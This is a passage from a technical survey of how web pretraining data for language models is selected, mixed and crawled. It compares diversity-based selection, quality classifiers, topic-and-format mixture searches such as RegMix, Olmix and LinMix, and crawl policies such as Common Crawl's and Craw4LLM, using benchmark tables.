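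Vendi scores do not track accuracy closely either. Ma, Huang and colleagues attribute DSIR's poor results to a collapse in variety, but DSIR's Vendi score is almost the same as random selection's. The quality classifier's selection is more varied than a random one by this measure, and it gives the most accurate model. So a low overall variety score cannot explain the problems with quality-filtered text, at least for DCLM's classifier. There is better evidence of a narrower problem with code.

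### Code that quality filters miss

The researchers measured the same models' loss on programming problems, in bits per byte. When the training text came only from the web, the loss was 2.56 for the leverage selection, 2.67 for the DCLM classifier's selection and 2.73 for random choice. The leverage and DCLM selections each kept 40% of the pool. The DCLM-filtered text therefore did worse than the more varied leverage selection but better than a random sample.

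They then used a simple hand-written classifier to count the code-related pages in each selection, and added three other quality scorers. For the last column, they mixed each web selection with 30% program code.

| Web selection (40% kept) | Pages related to code | Loss on code, web text plus program code |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage scores | 1,879 | 0.625 |
| DCLM's classifier | 1,544 | 0.637 |
| NemoCurator | 1,378 | 0.638 |
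| Random choice | 1,003 | 0.645 |
| QuRater | 837 | 0.640 |
| Dolma 3's classifier | 712 | 0.656 |

DCLM's classifier kept 18% fewer code pages than the leverage method, even though about 18% of the examples in OpenHermes 2.5, the larger part of its reference set, are about code. Two of the scorers kept fewer code pages than random choice did. Loss mostly rises as the number of code pages falls, though QuRater's selection gave a lower loss than a random one with more code. The counts are also very small. The researchers selected from about 30 million pages, so if the counts cover the whole selection, only about one page in 6,400 is about code even in the leverage selection. A few hundred pages could hardly change the loss alone. Technical pages that the simple classifier missed may account for more of the difference.

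Adding program code to the mixture narrows the gap but does not close it. Which code is added also matters. The researchers took it from StarCoderData, a large public collection, either at random or by keeping the half with the highest leverage scores.

| Web text (70% of tokens) | Program code (30%) | Loss on code | Accuracy on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM's classifier | Random | 0.663 | 50.46% |
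| DCLM's classifier | Leverage scores | 0.637 | 51.53% |
| Leverage scores | Random | 0.656 | 49.72% |
| Leverage scores | Leverage scores | 0.625 | 49.90% |

Training on web text selected for quality and code selected for variety gave the best overall result. That model had the highest general accuracy, and its loss on code was lower than that of either model trained on random code. Selecting both the web text and the code for variety reduced the loss on code further, but accuracy on the general benchmarks was 1.6 points lower. Using different criteria for text and code makes sense, because builders have reasonable classifiers for prose but no agreed test of what makes a program good training text. The size of the benefit is less certain, because when the researchers kept 40% of the code instead of half, the quality-filtered mixture's loss on code rose to 0.650, and it no longer beat a random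 web sample mixed with the same code.

### Choosing for quality and variety together

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Spokes*, judge the variety of a set of pages by how the pages would change a model. For each page they calculate a gradient, the direction in which training on that page would move the model's parameters. Two pages on different subjects can have similar gradients, in which case the second adds little. They measure the variety of the gradients with the Vendi score, and the result is called the G-Vendi score.

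Gradients take a lot of computation, so the researchers use a small model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, and only its last two layers. That still gives about 200 million numbers for each page. They compress these to 1,024 by random projection, which roughly preserves the similarities between pages. In a test that selected half of 200,000 documents, 95.5% of the documents chosen with the compressed gradients were also chosen by a version that kept 17,920 numbers per page.

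Spokes gives every page a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and adjusts them all over fewer than twenty rounds to maximise:

*α* × ln(average quality) + (1 − *α*) × ln(G-Vendi score)

Quality is the FineWeb-Edu classifier's score, and setting *α* to 0 selects for variety alone. At the end, Spokes keeps the pages with the largest weights. The researchers set *α* to 0.001 for DCLM and 0.0005 for FineWeb. Even at these small values, quality strongly influences the selection. The set chosen from DCLM shared 68.8% of its pages with a set selected for quality alone and 64.8% with one selected for variety alone.

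They trained models with one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each selection, about half of each pool. The scores are averages over ten benchmarks.

| Selection | DCLM | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 52.5% | 45.1% |
| SemDeDup | 52.5% | 44.0% |
| Spokes, variety only | 52.9% | 45.6% |
| Quality classifier only | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Spokes, quality and variety | 54.0% | 46.5% |

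Selecting for both quality and variety gave the best result on each corpus, even though the resulting DCLM set had a lower average quality score than the quality-only set (2.95 against 3.18). Its batches were more varied, with a G-Vendi score of 425 compared with 315 for the quality-only set. Selecting for variety alone gained about half a point over random choice, similar to the gain from leverage scores when half the pool was selected.

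The 1.9-point lead over the quality classifier on FineWeb comes largely from one test. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the quality-only model scored 49.5% and the combined one 63.7%. Averaged over the other nine benchmarks, the lead is about 0.6 points. The one-point lead on DCLM does not depend on a single test, but both results come from one training run per selection.

The optimisation took about 8 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, half as long as SemDeDup and a small fraction of the 576 hours for each training run. Lee and colleagues say that calculating gradients needs more computation than any other part of the method, and this computation would grow with the size of the pool.

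CuraWeb's sampler combines the two aims more simply. Li and colleagues sort the deduplicated pages into about 49,000 clusters and give each page a variety score, which is higher in loosely packed clusters that lie far from the others. The final score weights content value at 60% and variety at 40%, and a page's chance of selection rises more than proportionally with that score. Replacing this sampler with uniform sampling made the models worse, but the change removed both scores at once, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

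In practice, value seems to have outweighed variety. The researchers report the entropy of the corpus over 26 broad topics, which can be converted into an effective number of topics, as in the Vendi score. Raw Common Crawl has the equivalent of 21.7 equally large topics. CuraWeb has 21.4 after deduplication and 19.6 after a value cut-off and the sampler, which is far more than FineWeb-Edu's 13.3 and about the same as DCLM's 19.8.

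### Whether variety lets in noise

All these methods can also favor broken pages, because those are unusual too. Sachdeva and colleagues acknowledge that sparse regions of the embedding space contain outliers and noise as well as rare, useful pages, and an embedding alone is not enough to reliably separate them. The embedding of a page of scrambled characters may point in a direction that no sensible page's does, which would give it a very high leverage score. If 2% of a pool is garbled and a method keeps half the pages, including every garbled one, 4% of the result will be garbled.

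Ma, Huang and colleagues selected for variety only after applying rules much like FineWeb's, which remove most garbled pages. The leverage score also limits repeated noise, because once a set contains several scrambled pages of one type, their direction is no longer rare. This protection is limited because the count starts again in every batch of 1,024 pages.

A stricter reply is to include quality in the criterion, as Spokes and CuraWeb do, so that a page must be both unusual and reasonably good. The Spokes results support this, since the combined selection beat variety alone by 1.1 points on DCLM and 0.9 on FineWeb. But they also suggest that noise did less harm than the objection implies. FineWeb is less filtered than DCLM and should contain more poor pages for a variety method to pick up, yet variety alone beat random choice by about as much on FineWeb (0.5 points) as on DCLM (0.4).

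Rules cannot catch noise that looks like good prose, such as a fluent page of invented facts. Such a page's embedding may not stand out either, in which case selecting for variety neither favours nor removes it. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Ma, Huang and colleagues counted the broken or false pages in their selections. Counting them would directly measure how much noise gets in.

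## Choosing the mixture of topics and formats

Sampling for variety spreads a corpus across an embedding space without anyone deciding how much medicine, fiction or shopping it should contain. To control this, a developer must divide the pool into named domains and set a share for each. Early open corpora made this easy because they combined separate sources, such as Wikipedia and Reddit, that could each serve as a domain. A crawl has no such divisions, and website addresses are a poor substitute. In the 200-billion-token corpus that Wettig and colleagues used, 18,500 websites supplied more than a thousand pages each, and another 14.7 million supplied fewer.

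### Labelling pages by topic and format

The WebOrganizer tool labels each page with one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. The topic is the page's subject, and the format is its style, purpose and origin. A curry recipe has the topic "food and dining" and the format "tutorial", while a restaurant review has the same topic but the format "user review".

Wettig and colleagues drafted both lists after looking at existing ones, including a volunteer-run web directory and Google's advertising categories. They then had Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, sort sample pages, and revised the lists after reading its answers. They merged comment sections with discussion forums because the model could not reliably separate them, and merged small subjects into larger ones. Mathematics, for example, became part of "science and technology", so a mixture built on these topics cannot increase the share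 of mathematics without also increasing the share of biology.

Running the large model on a whole crawl would take far too much computation, so the researchers trained a classifier with 140 million parameters to imitate it. For each training page, the large model gave a probability to every category, such as 70% health and 30% food, and the small one learned to reproduce those probabilities. It trained first on a million pages labelled by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then on 80,000 labelled by the 405-billion-parameter one. On pages where the large model gave its top category a probability of at least 75%, the small model chose the same topic 93.5% of the time and the same format 91.8% of the time. These figures exclude the harder pages, which were 14% of the sample for topics and 21% for formats.

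Clustering embeddings would have divided the corpus without any of this work, but the clusters matched topics much better than formats. The researchers made 24 clusters and calculated the normalised mutual information between clusters and labels, which is 0 if knowing one reveals nothing about the other and 1 if each determines the other. It was 0.46 for topics but only 0.13 for formats, and 576 clusters gave nearly the same results. Clustering apparently groups a chemistry lecture with a chemistry forum thread, so clusters are a poor guide to how much of a corpus is tutorials and how much is product pages. The normalised mutual information between topics and formats was also low, at 0.10.

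By format, the corpus was 22.9% personal blogs, 11.5% product pages, 3.6% tutorials and 2.7% academic writing. No topic had more than 8.1%.

### Searching for the weights

The ideal search would train the full model on every candidate mixture. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, treats almost all existing methods as approximations of that search that use less compute. DoReMi, from 2023, needs only one or two small runs. As *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) explains, DoReMi trains a small model with group distributionally robust optimisation, which keeps shifting weight towards the domains where the model does worst. The developer then uses the final domain weights to train the large model.

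Most methods of this kind aim for low loss on the training domains themselves. Wettig and colleagues wanted better benchmark results, so they adapted RegMix, a 2024 method that predicts a model's results from its mixture:

1. Draw 512 random mixtures, scattered around the corpus's own proportions.
2. Train a model with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of each mixture, and measure its loss on the correct answers to MMLU and HellaSwag questions.
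3. Fit a regression model, in this case a collection of decision trees, that predicts the loss from the 24 weights.
4. Search for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss.

Training the 512 small models took about 360 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, roughly as long as training two of the later billion-parameter models. The regression's predicted ranking of 50 held-out mixtures had a correlation of 0.91 with their true ranking.

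The search could not raise any domain above 6.5 times its share of the corpus. Each final model needed about 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens, so using every page in a domain would give it about 6.7 times its original share, and going higher would require repeating pages. This cap strongly affected the result. Science and technology made up 4.1% of the corpus, so its limit was 26.7%, and the mixture for MMLU gave it 26.3%. Without the cap, its share might have been higher.

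There are 576 pairs of topic and format, too many for a reliable search of this kind. The researchers therefore searched for topic weights and format weights separately and multiplied them:

share of a pair = share of its topic × share of its format

The mixture for both benchmarks was 25.5% science and technology and 16.9% academic writing, so scientific papers should make up 4.3% of the tokens (25.5% × 16.9%), or 1.3 billion out of 30 billion. If topic and format were independent in the crawl, the corpus would contain only about 0.2 billion tokens of them (4.1% × 2.7% × 200 billion). It probably contains more, because academic writing is often scientific, but some topic-format pairs do run out. When that happened, the researchers used every available page and took more from the other pairs to compensate.

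The low overlap between topic and format shows that the two labels vary fairly independently across pages, but their benefits to a model may still interact. A programming tutorial might help more than the separate weights for programming and tutorials imply, and multiplying those weights cannot capture the extra benefit.

### What mixing added to a quality classifier

The final models had one billion parameters, and all the mixtures in the table aim at MMLU and HellaSwag together.

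| Selection | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 30.3% | 57.5% | 51.6% |
| Mixture of 24 clusters | 31.8% | 59.4% | 53.2% |
| Mixture of topics | 31.4% | 56.2% | 53.7% |
| Mixture of formats | 31.7% | 60.9% | 53.4% |
| Topics and formats | 32.7% | 60.1% | 54.6% |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 34.3% | 56.0% | 54.2% |
| FineWeb-Edu, topics and formats | 34.2% | 62.5% | 56.2% |
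| DCLM classifier | 33.4% | 59.0% | 55.1% |
| DCLM, topics and formats | 33.8% | 63.1% | 56.1% |

Mixing alone did about as well as the FineWeb-Edu classifier, with a 0.4-point difference that is well within the noise for models of this size. Combining them added another 2 points, much of it from HellaSwag, where the classifier had lowered the score and mixing more than made up the loss. On the seven benchmarks that the search did not use, mixing raised scores by 3.2 points for the unfiltered corpus, 1.6 for FineWeb-Edu and 0.7 for DCLM. So the benefit extends beyond the target tests, but it is smaller when a good classifier has already filtered the data.

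### A mixture represents its target

The mixtures tuned for MMLU alone and for HellaSwag alone are very different. The table gives some of the largest changes in share.

| Domain | Corpus | Mixture for MMLU | Mixture for HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 26.3% | 2.3% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.0% | 5.1% |
| Home and hobbies | 5.9% | 1.1% | 16.5% |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3% | 0.1% | 12.3% |
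| Academic writing | 2.7% | 16.8% | 1.9% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 5.3% | 20.2% |

Each mixture suits the subject matter of its test, and neither resembles the web. Whether either corpus is "high quality" therefore depends on the test. Compared with no mixing, the MMLU mixture raised the MMLU score from 30.2% to 33.2% but lowered the HellaSwag score by 3.4 points, to 54.1%. The HellaSwag mixture raised the HellaSwag score to 61.4% and left the MMLU score unchanged.

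For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues tuned mixtures for question answering, mathematics and code, and trained a billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of each mixture. The scores are losses in bits per byte.

| Mixture | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 1.017 | 0.719 | 0.592 |
| Tuned for question answering | 0.972 | 0.643 | 0.535 |
| Tuned for mathematics | 0.979 | 0.586 | 0.497 |
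| Tuned for code | 0.986 | 0.619 | 0.481 |
| Final Olmo 3 mixture | 0.995 | 0.617 | 0.489 |

Each tuned mixture did best on its own target, but here each also beat the natural proportions on the other two, so these three targets evidently conflict less than MMLU and HellaSwag do. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the final mixture's slightly higher losses to the compromise between targets. That can't be the whole reason, because the mixture tuned for code beat it on question answering and code and almost matched it on mathematics. They built the final mixture in stages, fixing some proportions before searching for others, which may also have raised its losses.

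### Cheaper and finer searches

Later work has mostly kept RegMix's plan but questioned its settings. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray et al., 2026) describes the method behind the Olmo 3 mixture and tabulates the settings of earlier methods.

| Method | Size of small models | Number of runs | Number of domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegMix | 1 million parameters | 512 | 17 |
| WebOrganizer's version of RegMix | 50 million | 512 | 24 |
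| Nemotron-CLIMB | 350 million | 112 | 21 |
| Olmix | 30 million | 3 per domain, plus 3 | Any |

Nemotron-CLIMB (2025) forms its domains by clustering and repeats the search in several rounds. To test how small the models can be, Chen and colleagues trained small and billion-parameter models on the same mixtures. Mixture rankings from models with at least 15 million parameters had a correlation of about 0.89 with those from the large models, compared with 0.73 for models with one million. RegMix's published code turned out to use models with closer to 15 million parameters. The number of runs needed grew in proportion to the number of domains, so 24 topics would need about 75 runs, whereas WebOrganizer used 512.

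Part of that saving comes from a simpler regression. Olmix predicts the loss on each task as *c* + exp(*A* · *p*), where *p* is the list of domain shares, *A* holds one number per domain and *c* is a constant. This formula was the best of those tested with about 75 runs or more, while decision trees needed more than 118 runs to fit well. Choosing the mixture with the lowest predicted loss gave worse models than adding a penalty for moving far from the natural proportions, probably because a search without the penalty also favors mixtures whose loss the regression underestimates.

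Olmix caps each domain's share of the mixture by limiting how often its pages repeat. If a domain has *N* tokens, the training run uses *R*, and the domain's pages may appear at most *k* times on average, its share can be at most *kN* / *R*. With *k* = 4, a domain of 50 billion tokens can make up at most 20% of a trillion-token run. As Chen and colleagues loosened this limit, the share of software development kept rising and that of literature fell. Literature had apparently received its share mainly because more useful domains had reached their caps.

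Developers also add and revise datasets while they work, which would normally mean starting the search again. Olmix keeps the proportions among the unchanged domains fixed and treats those domains as one block. Suppose three domains have shares of 25%, 25% and 50%, and a developer adds a fourth. The new search only divides the tokens between the block and the new domain. If it gives the block 40% and the new domain 60%, the final shares are 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%. Over five updates, ending with 64 domains, this method took 216 small runs and improved the average loss of billion-parameter models by 11.6% over natural proportions. Repeating the full search each time took 832 runs and improved it by 12.2%.

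Ettinger and colleagues used this approach for Olmo 3, choosing web pages by topic but not by format. Their mixture greatly increased the share of science and software development pages and slightly lowered performance on 13 of 54 tasks. A fast fastText classifier assigned the topic labels. According to the reference labels, about a third of the pages it placed in science and technology belonged elsewhere, so much of the extra science in the mixture may be something else.

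The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that searches for a mixture by sampling around one chosen by hand. It reports large gains in coding and mathematics, which were among the system's targets. *Domain2Vec* (2025) picks a mixture without any training runs, even of small models. It describes each dataset as a combination of basic domains and assumes that training text works best when it is distributed like the evaluation text.

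*LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) reuses WebOrganizer's corpus and directly weights the 288 largest pairs of topic and format, or domains, which cover 94% of the text. With so many domains, the usual random mixtures have to stay close to the natural proportions, because most others would exceed a domain's cap. The small models trained on these mixtures then differ too little for a regression to learn from. LinMix instead puts the domains in random order and fills each to its cap until the mixture is complete, leaving the remaining domains empty. The next run uses the reverse order. The resulting contrasts are clear enough for a plain linear regression with one coefficient per domain. The final mixture fills the domains with the highest coefficients first.

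| Method | HellaSwag, 24 topics | HellaSwag, 288 pairs | ARC, 24 topics | ARC, 288 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 54.3% | 54.1% | 43.7% | 43.6% |
| RegMix | 56.3% | 54.7% | 49.6% | 44.9% |
| Olmix | 55.0% | 55.0% | 48.6% | 43.5% |
| LinMix | 56.8% | 61.5% | 51.0% | 51.1% |

Each score comes from a single billion-parameter model tuned for that benchmark. Finer domains raised LinMix's score by almost five points on HellaSwag, which depends heavily on format, but barely helped on ARC's science questions. The other methods gained nothing or got worse with 288 pairs. Baniecki and colleagues did not test WebOrganizer's shortcut of multiplying two sets of weights, so it is unclear how much of the HellaSwag gain it would have produced.

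The search trained 1,024 models, each with 60 million parameters, on 2 billion tokens apiece. If compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the search took nearly four times as much compute as training the final model. That makes sense only if the same mixture also works for a much larger model.

LinMix also shows how narrowly a search can fit its target. With 24 topics available, its simplest solution for HellaSwag allocated all the tokens to health, home and hobbies, food and dining, and adult content. A version that assumed diminishing returns from each topic spread the tokens over eight topics and produced a better model.

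### Quality classifiers as hidden mixtures

A quality classifier also changes the mixture, because it keeps a larger fraction of some topics and formats than of others. Wettig and colleagues measured this for two classifiers. The FineWeb-Edu classifier raised the share of science and technology from 4.1% to 15.8% and that of encyclopedia-style articles from 3.6% to 15.2%, and cut entertainment from 8.1% to 1.6%. After filtering with the DCLM classifier, entertainment made up 8.8%, and comment sections rose from 8.3% to 12.4%, perhaps because the classifier's reference set includes forum answers.

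They then tested how much of each classifier's benefit came from these shares alone by building new training sets with the same shares of topics and formats, but with pages picked at random within each domain. The percentages in brackets are the fractions of the classifier's gain over the unfiltered corpus that the random pages recovered.

| Selection | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 54.2% | 55.1% |
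| Random pages, same topic shares | 52.4% (29%) | 51.8% (9%) |
| Random pages, same format shares | 52.5% (33%) | 52.0% (16%) |
| Random pages, same shares of both | 53.8% (84%) | 52.8% (35%) |

Most of FineWeb-Edu's gain thus seems to come from favouring certain kinds of page, while DCLM's classifier does more to find the better pages within each kind. The 84% is a rough figure because the whole gain is only 2.6 points, so an error of half a point in the random pages' score would change that share to about 65% or just over 100%.

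The classifiers also changed the text in ways that the domain shares do not capture. On ordinary web text, perplexity, another way of expressing loss, was 12.1 for the model trained without filtering, 12.9 for the one trained on random pages in FineWeb-Edu's domain shares, and 14.7 for the one trained on FineWeb-Edu's own selection. Choosing pages within each domain therefore caused most of the increase in perplexity, while adding only 0.4 points to the model's benchmark average.

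### A separate threshold for each domain

Mixing and scoring can work together, with the mixture setting how many tokens each domain supplies and the classifier selecting the pages. Wettig and colleagues ranked the pages in each domain by score and took them from the top until they had enough, so each domain had its own threshold. They did this for each pair of topic and format, but the table, calculated from their published shares, uses topics alone to make the effect easier to see. It gives the fraction of each topic that is kept when the run needs 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens.

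| Topic | One FineWeb-Edu threshold for all pages | Separate thresholds, mixture for both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 58% | 93% |
| Health | 33% | 16% |
| Home and hobbies | 8% | 28% |
| Entertainment | 3% | 7% |

Separate thresholds for each topic mean that a page about gardening is compared on educational value only with other pages about homes and hobbies, rather than with physics lectures, as it would be under a single threshold. The first row shows the drawback, which is that the classifier can reject almost nothing when a mixture requires nearly all of a topic's pages.

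Olmo 3 eases this problem by repeating good pages. Ettinger and colleagues discarded the lowest-quality 40% of the text in each topic and sampled the rest at a rate that rises with quality, up to a limit of seven copies for the best of their 20 quality tiers. The average number of copies across the whole topic has to match the mixture. If a topic has 100 billion tokens and the mixture requires 150 billion, the average must be 1.5 copies. For example, the number of copies could rise in a straight line from zero at the 40th percentile of quality to five at the top, so a page at the 70th percentile would appear 2.5 times.

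In billion-parameter models, using both mixing and repeating by quality gave lower losses than either method alone on question answering, mathematics and code. The losses were 0.993, 0.758 and 0.783 respectively with both methods, compared with 1.005, 0.778 and 0.872 for mixing alone and 1.022, 0.821 and 0.809 for repeating by quality alone.

### CuraWeb's sampler

Li and colleagues sampled individual pages for CuraWeb without setting topic shares, so the mixture follows from which pages were chosen. Their sampler gives each of the 6.4 billion pages left after deduplication a value score, the sum of a model's ratings for knowledge, education, helpfulness and reasoning, and discards pages that score 1 or less. The score excludes ratings for writing and coherence because the team had already used them to remove badly written pages. An earlier method, SampleMix, added ratings for presentation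 and content together, and Li and colleagues found that it kept wordy, illogical pages and lost insightful technical ones with small flaws.

The sampler combines value with the variety score in a 60:40 ratio, rescales the result to run from 0 to 1 and draws pages by "power sampling", in which a page with rescaled score *x* has a chance of selection proportional to:

*xⁿ* × σ(*k*(*x* − *a*))

The power *n* widens the gap between high and low scores. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, acting as a soft threshold at *a* whose sharpness is set by *k*. With invented settings of *n* = 3, *k* = 10 and *a* = 0.5, a page scoring 0.8 is about 28 times as likely to be chosen as one scoring 0.4. SampleMix used a softmax, which in its simplest form makes the chance proportional to *eˣ*. The higher-scoring page would then be only about 1.5 times as likely to be chosen.

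The resulting corpus is still spread fairly widely across topics. Its three largest topics make up 26.5% of the pages, compared with 48.2% for FineWeb-Edu. In models with three billion parameters, CuraWeb led DCLM, the best of the other corpora, by an average of 1.8 points, but that lead is due to the whole pipeline and not the sampler alone. The lead was 1.95 points when the researchers extended training from 200 billion tokens to a trillion.

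Almost nine-tenths of CuraWeb's gain over DCLM at 200 billion tokens comes from three tests: MMLU, its harder version MMLU-Pro, and school mathematics problems. On the other seven, CuraWeb averages 58.6% and DCLM 58.4%, and CuraWeb is slightly behind on HellaSwag. Based on WebOrganizer's results, this is roughly what we would expect from a corpus whose sampler had raised the share of science, technology and mathematics.

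## Choosing which pages to crawl

Filtering, mixing and other later steps can use only the pages that a crawler has saved, and a crawler saves only part of the web. In 2023 Common Crawl's internal database listed about 25 billion addresses, and each crawl fetched about 3 billion pages.

### How Common Crawl divides its effort

Common Crawl gives each site a budget of pages according to how other sites link to it. A site here means a registered name such as wikipedia.org, and a host is one part of it, such as en.wikipedia.org. The ranking uses harmonic centrality:

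centrality of site *x* = sum of 1 / *d(y, x)* over all other sites *y*

Here *d(y, x)* is the smallest number of links that lead from *y* to *x*. A site that four others link to directly, and that ten more reach in two steps, scores 4 + 10/2 = 9. Baack (2024) interviewed Common Crawl's director and main engineer for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*. He reports that staff prefer this measure to PageRank, which gives more weight to links from important sites, because they find it better at avoiding spam.

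In the mailing-list thread *URL seeds?*, the engineer's reply to Allison (2024) describes the crawl as a stratified sample in which each site's rank sets its sample size. According to Nagel, the limit in 2022 was 35 million addresses for each of the top sites and 1,000 for each site that was new or ranked below 64 million.

Common Crawl notes on its statistics page that the largest sites still end up with too few pages for their importance. The crawler waits at least five seconds between requests to the same host, and fetching takes 14 days, so it can collect at most about 242,000 pages per host. English Wikipedia has millions of articles on a single host, so any one crawl holds only a sample of them.

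A thousand addresses may cover a small site completely, but the crawler is less likely to choose a site that few others link to. Baack argues that this makes the writing of digitally marginalised communities less likely to appear in the crawl. Repeating the crawl each month helps only partly, because many of the addresses have appeared in earlier crawls. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) divides the archive into a core of well-linked addresses, which any reasonable policy would keep fetching, and a changing outer shell whose contents depend on the crawler's policy.

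English made up 46.6% of the crawl's pages in 2022, and Nagel lists reasons why this share may be too high. The crawler asks for pages in American English and runs from Virginia, so multilingual sites may send it their English version. Servers near Virginia also respond faster. An average page took 0.9 seconds to fetch from a .us address and 2.0 seconds from a Vietnamese one. But about half of the million most visited sites are also mainly in English, so the crawl does not clearly over-represent English by that standard.

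### Sites that refuse crawlers

A site's owner can use a file called robots.txt to tell named crawlers which pages to avoid. Compliance is voluntary, but Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, complies. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected these files from the million most visited sites in September 2025. Of those sites, 9.5% blocked CCBot and 10.6% blocked GPTBot, which gathers training data for OpenAI.

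| Group of sites | Share that block GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Thousand most visited | 25.2% |
| Shopping | 4.0% |
| Education | 9.0% |
| News outlets | 34.2% |
| News outlets rated high for factual reporting | 55.4% |
| News outlets rated low for factual reporting | 3.7% |

The factual ratings come from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. A smaller count from October 2026 suggests that most new companies take no position on AI crawlers. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) examined 569 startups' sites and found that 82.1% did not name any of fourteen AI crawlers in a robots.txt file. The other 17.9% named at least one, but a site can name a crawler without blocking it.

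If reliable news sites block crawlers, unreliable sources could make up a larger share of new crawls. In FineWeb, the share of tokens from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46% in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025, although Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused such shifts. But the share of FineWeb's tokens that passed the FineWeb-Edu cut-off for educational scores rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

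A new block stops later crawls but leaves older copies in the archive, so some developers apply current blocks to those copies as well. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open multilingual model, did this for FineWeb and FineWeb2 and lost more tokens in English than in other languages.

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how excluding sites that block AI crawlers affects a model. Removing every site that blocked an AI crawler as of January 2025 removed 8% of FineWeb-Edu's tokens, mostly from news, science and health publishers. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of each version. The model trained on the full corpus averaged 42.5% on ten general benchmarks, and the one trained on the reduced corpus averaged 42.8%. That lead comes from Winogrande, where the second model scored 5.3 points higher. On the other nine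 benchmarks it averaged 0.3 points lower, which is too little to count as a difference.

Removing 1,158 news publishers as well made almost no difference, perhaps because other sites republish their articles. The reduced corpus did give worse results in narrower areas, including facts from tables and lists and deliberately misleading claims. Adding blocked medical pages late in training improved medical knowledge.

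Coverage of rare facts may fall by more than an 8% loss of tokens suggests. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a benchmark of short factual questions, dropped every question whose source pages belonged to publishers that restrict AI use. This removed 30.4% of the questions, many of them about facts that only a few sites report.

### Following links by estimated training value

Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025), in *Craw4LLM*, built a crawler that follows a quality score instead of link counts. It needs some starting addresses, a classifier and a target number of pages, and it works in rounds:

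1. Download every new page that the current batch links to.
2. Score each one with DCLM's quality classifier and place it in a queue, highest score first.
3. Move the top 10,000 pages from the queue into the corpus, and use them as the next batch.
4. Stop when the corpus holds 20 million pages.

This works because good pages tend to link to other good pages. The researchers found that a page's score correlates with the average score of pages one and two links away.

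They tested the method by simulating crawls of ClueWeb22, a snapshot of 900 million English pages from a commercial search engine's index, starting from 10,000 random pages. For comparison, they also simulated a crawler that visits the most-linked pages first and one that chooses pages at random. The ideal selection was a random sample from the 10% of pages in the snapshot that the same classifier scored highest. They trained a 411-million-parameter model on 32.9 billion tokens from each selection. Scores are on DCLM's combined scale, where 0 is the score for random guessing.

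| Selection of 20 million pages | Pages downloaded | Score | Share of the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 900 million | 22.4 | 100% |
| Craw4LLM | About 46 million | 21.3 | 95.3% |
| Random crawl, best half kept | 40 million | 19.6 | 87.7% |
| Most-linked first, best half kept | 40 million | 18.7 | 83.3% |
| Random crawl, all kept | 20 million | 17.5 | 78.1% |
| Most-linked first, all kept | 20 million | 15.6 | 69.5% |

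Craw4LLM reached 95.3% of ideal performance with a corpus of 20 million pages, or 2.2% of the snapshot. A crawler that visits the most-linked pages first would need 96 million pages to match that result, a number the researchers extrapolated from smaller crawls. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) merges these two comparisons when it reports that Craw4LLM reached over 95% of ideal performance by crawling 21% of the addresses, since the 21% is 20 million as a share of 96 million.

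Both percentages leave out some downloads, because the crawler has to fetch a page before it can score it, and most of the pages it fetched stayed in the queue. Counting those, it downloaded 48% as many pages as the most-linked-first crawler would need, so it reduces the load on website owners by about half, not four-fifths.

The fairest comparison is with the random crawl that kept its best half, since the two downloaded similar numbers of pages. Craw4LLM leads by 1.7 points, but the researchers trained each model only once. Craw4LLM did better on world knowledge (24.9 against 20.2) but worse on reading comprehension (8.3 against 12.6). ClueWeb22 also contains only pages that a search engine had already selected for indexing, so a crawler on the open web would find far more junk.

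### Sampling each host before going deeper

Scoring every page takes a lot of downloads and computation. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) asks whether a crawler could judge a whole host from a few pages. In this Common Crawl Foundation study, ten classifiers scored 3.01 million pages on 532,628 hosts. Differences between hosts accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation in scores, depending on the classifier, and differences between pages on the same host accounted for the rest.

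The proposed crawler fetches three pages from each host, scores them, and then fetches the rest of its pages from the hosts with the largest share of good pages. Suppose two hosts have 1,000 pages each, with 60% good pages on one and 5% on the other. If the crawler can fetch 1,000 pages in total, taking 500 from each host gives 325 good pages. Sampling three from each and taking the rest from the better host gives about 598.

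In simulations on pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, this policy collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same depth. The advantage shrank to 1.7 times as the budget grew. Crawling hosts with high centrality more deeply was barely better than crawling every host to the same depth.

Centrality was also a poor guide to which hosts to crawl. When the crawl was limited to 10% of the pages, crawling by centrality found between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many good pages as crawling in random order, depending on the classifier. Crawling with perfect knowledge of each host's quality would have found 4.0 to 8.0 times as many. Crawling by centrality also reached only 223 address endings, such as .uk or .edu, compared with 422 for a random order.

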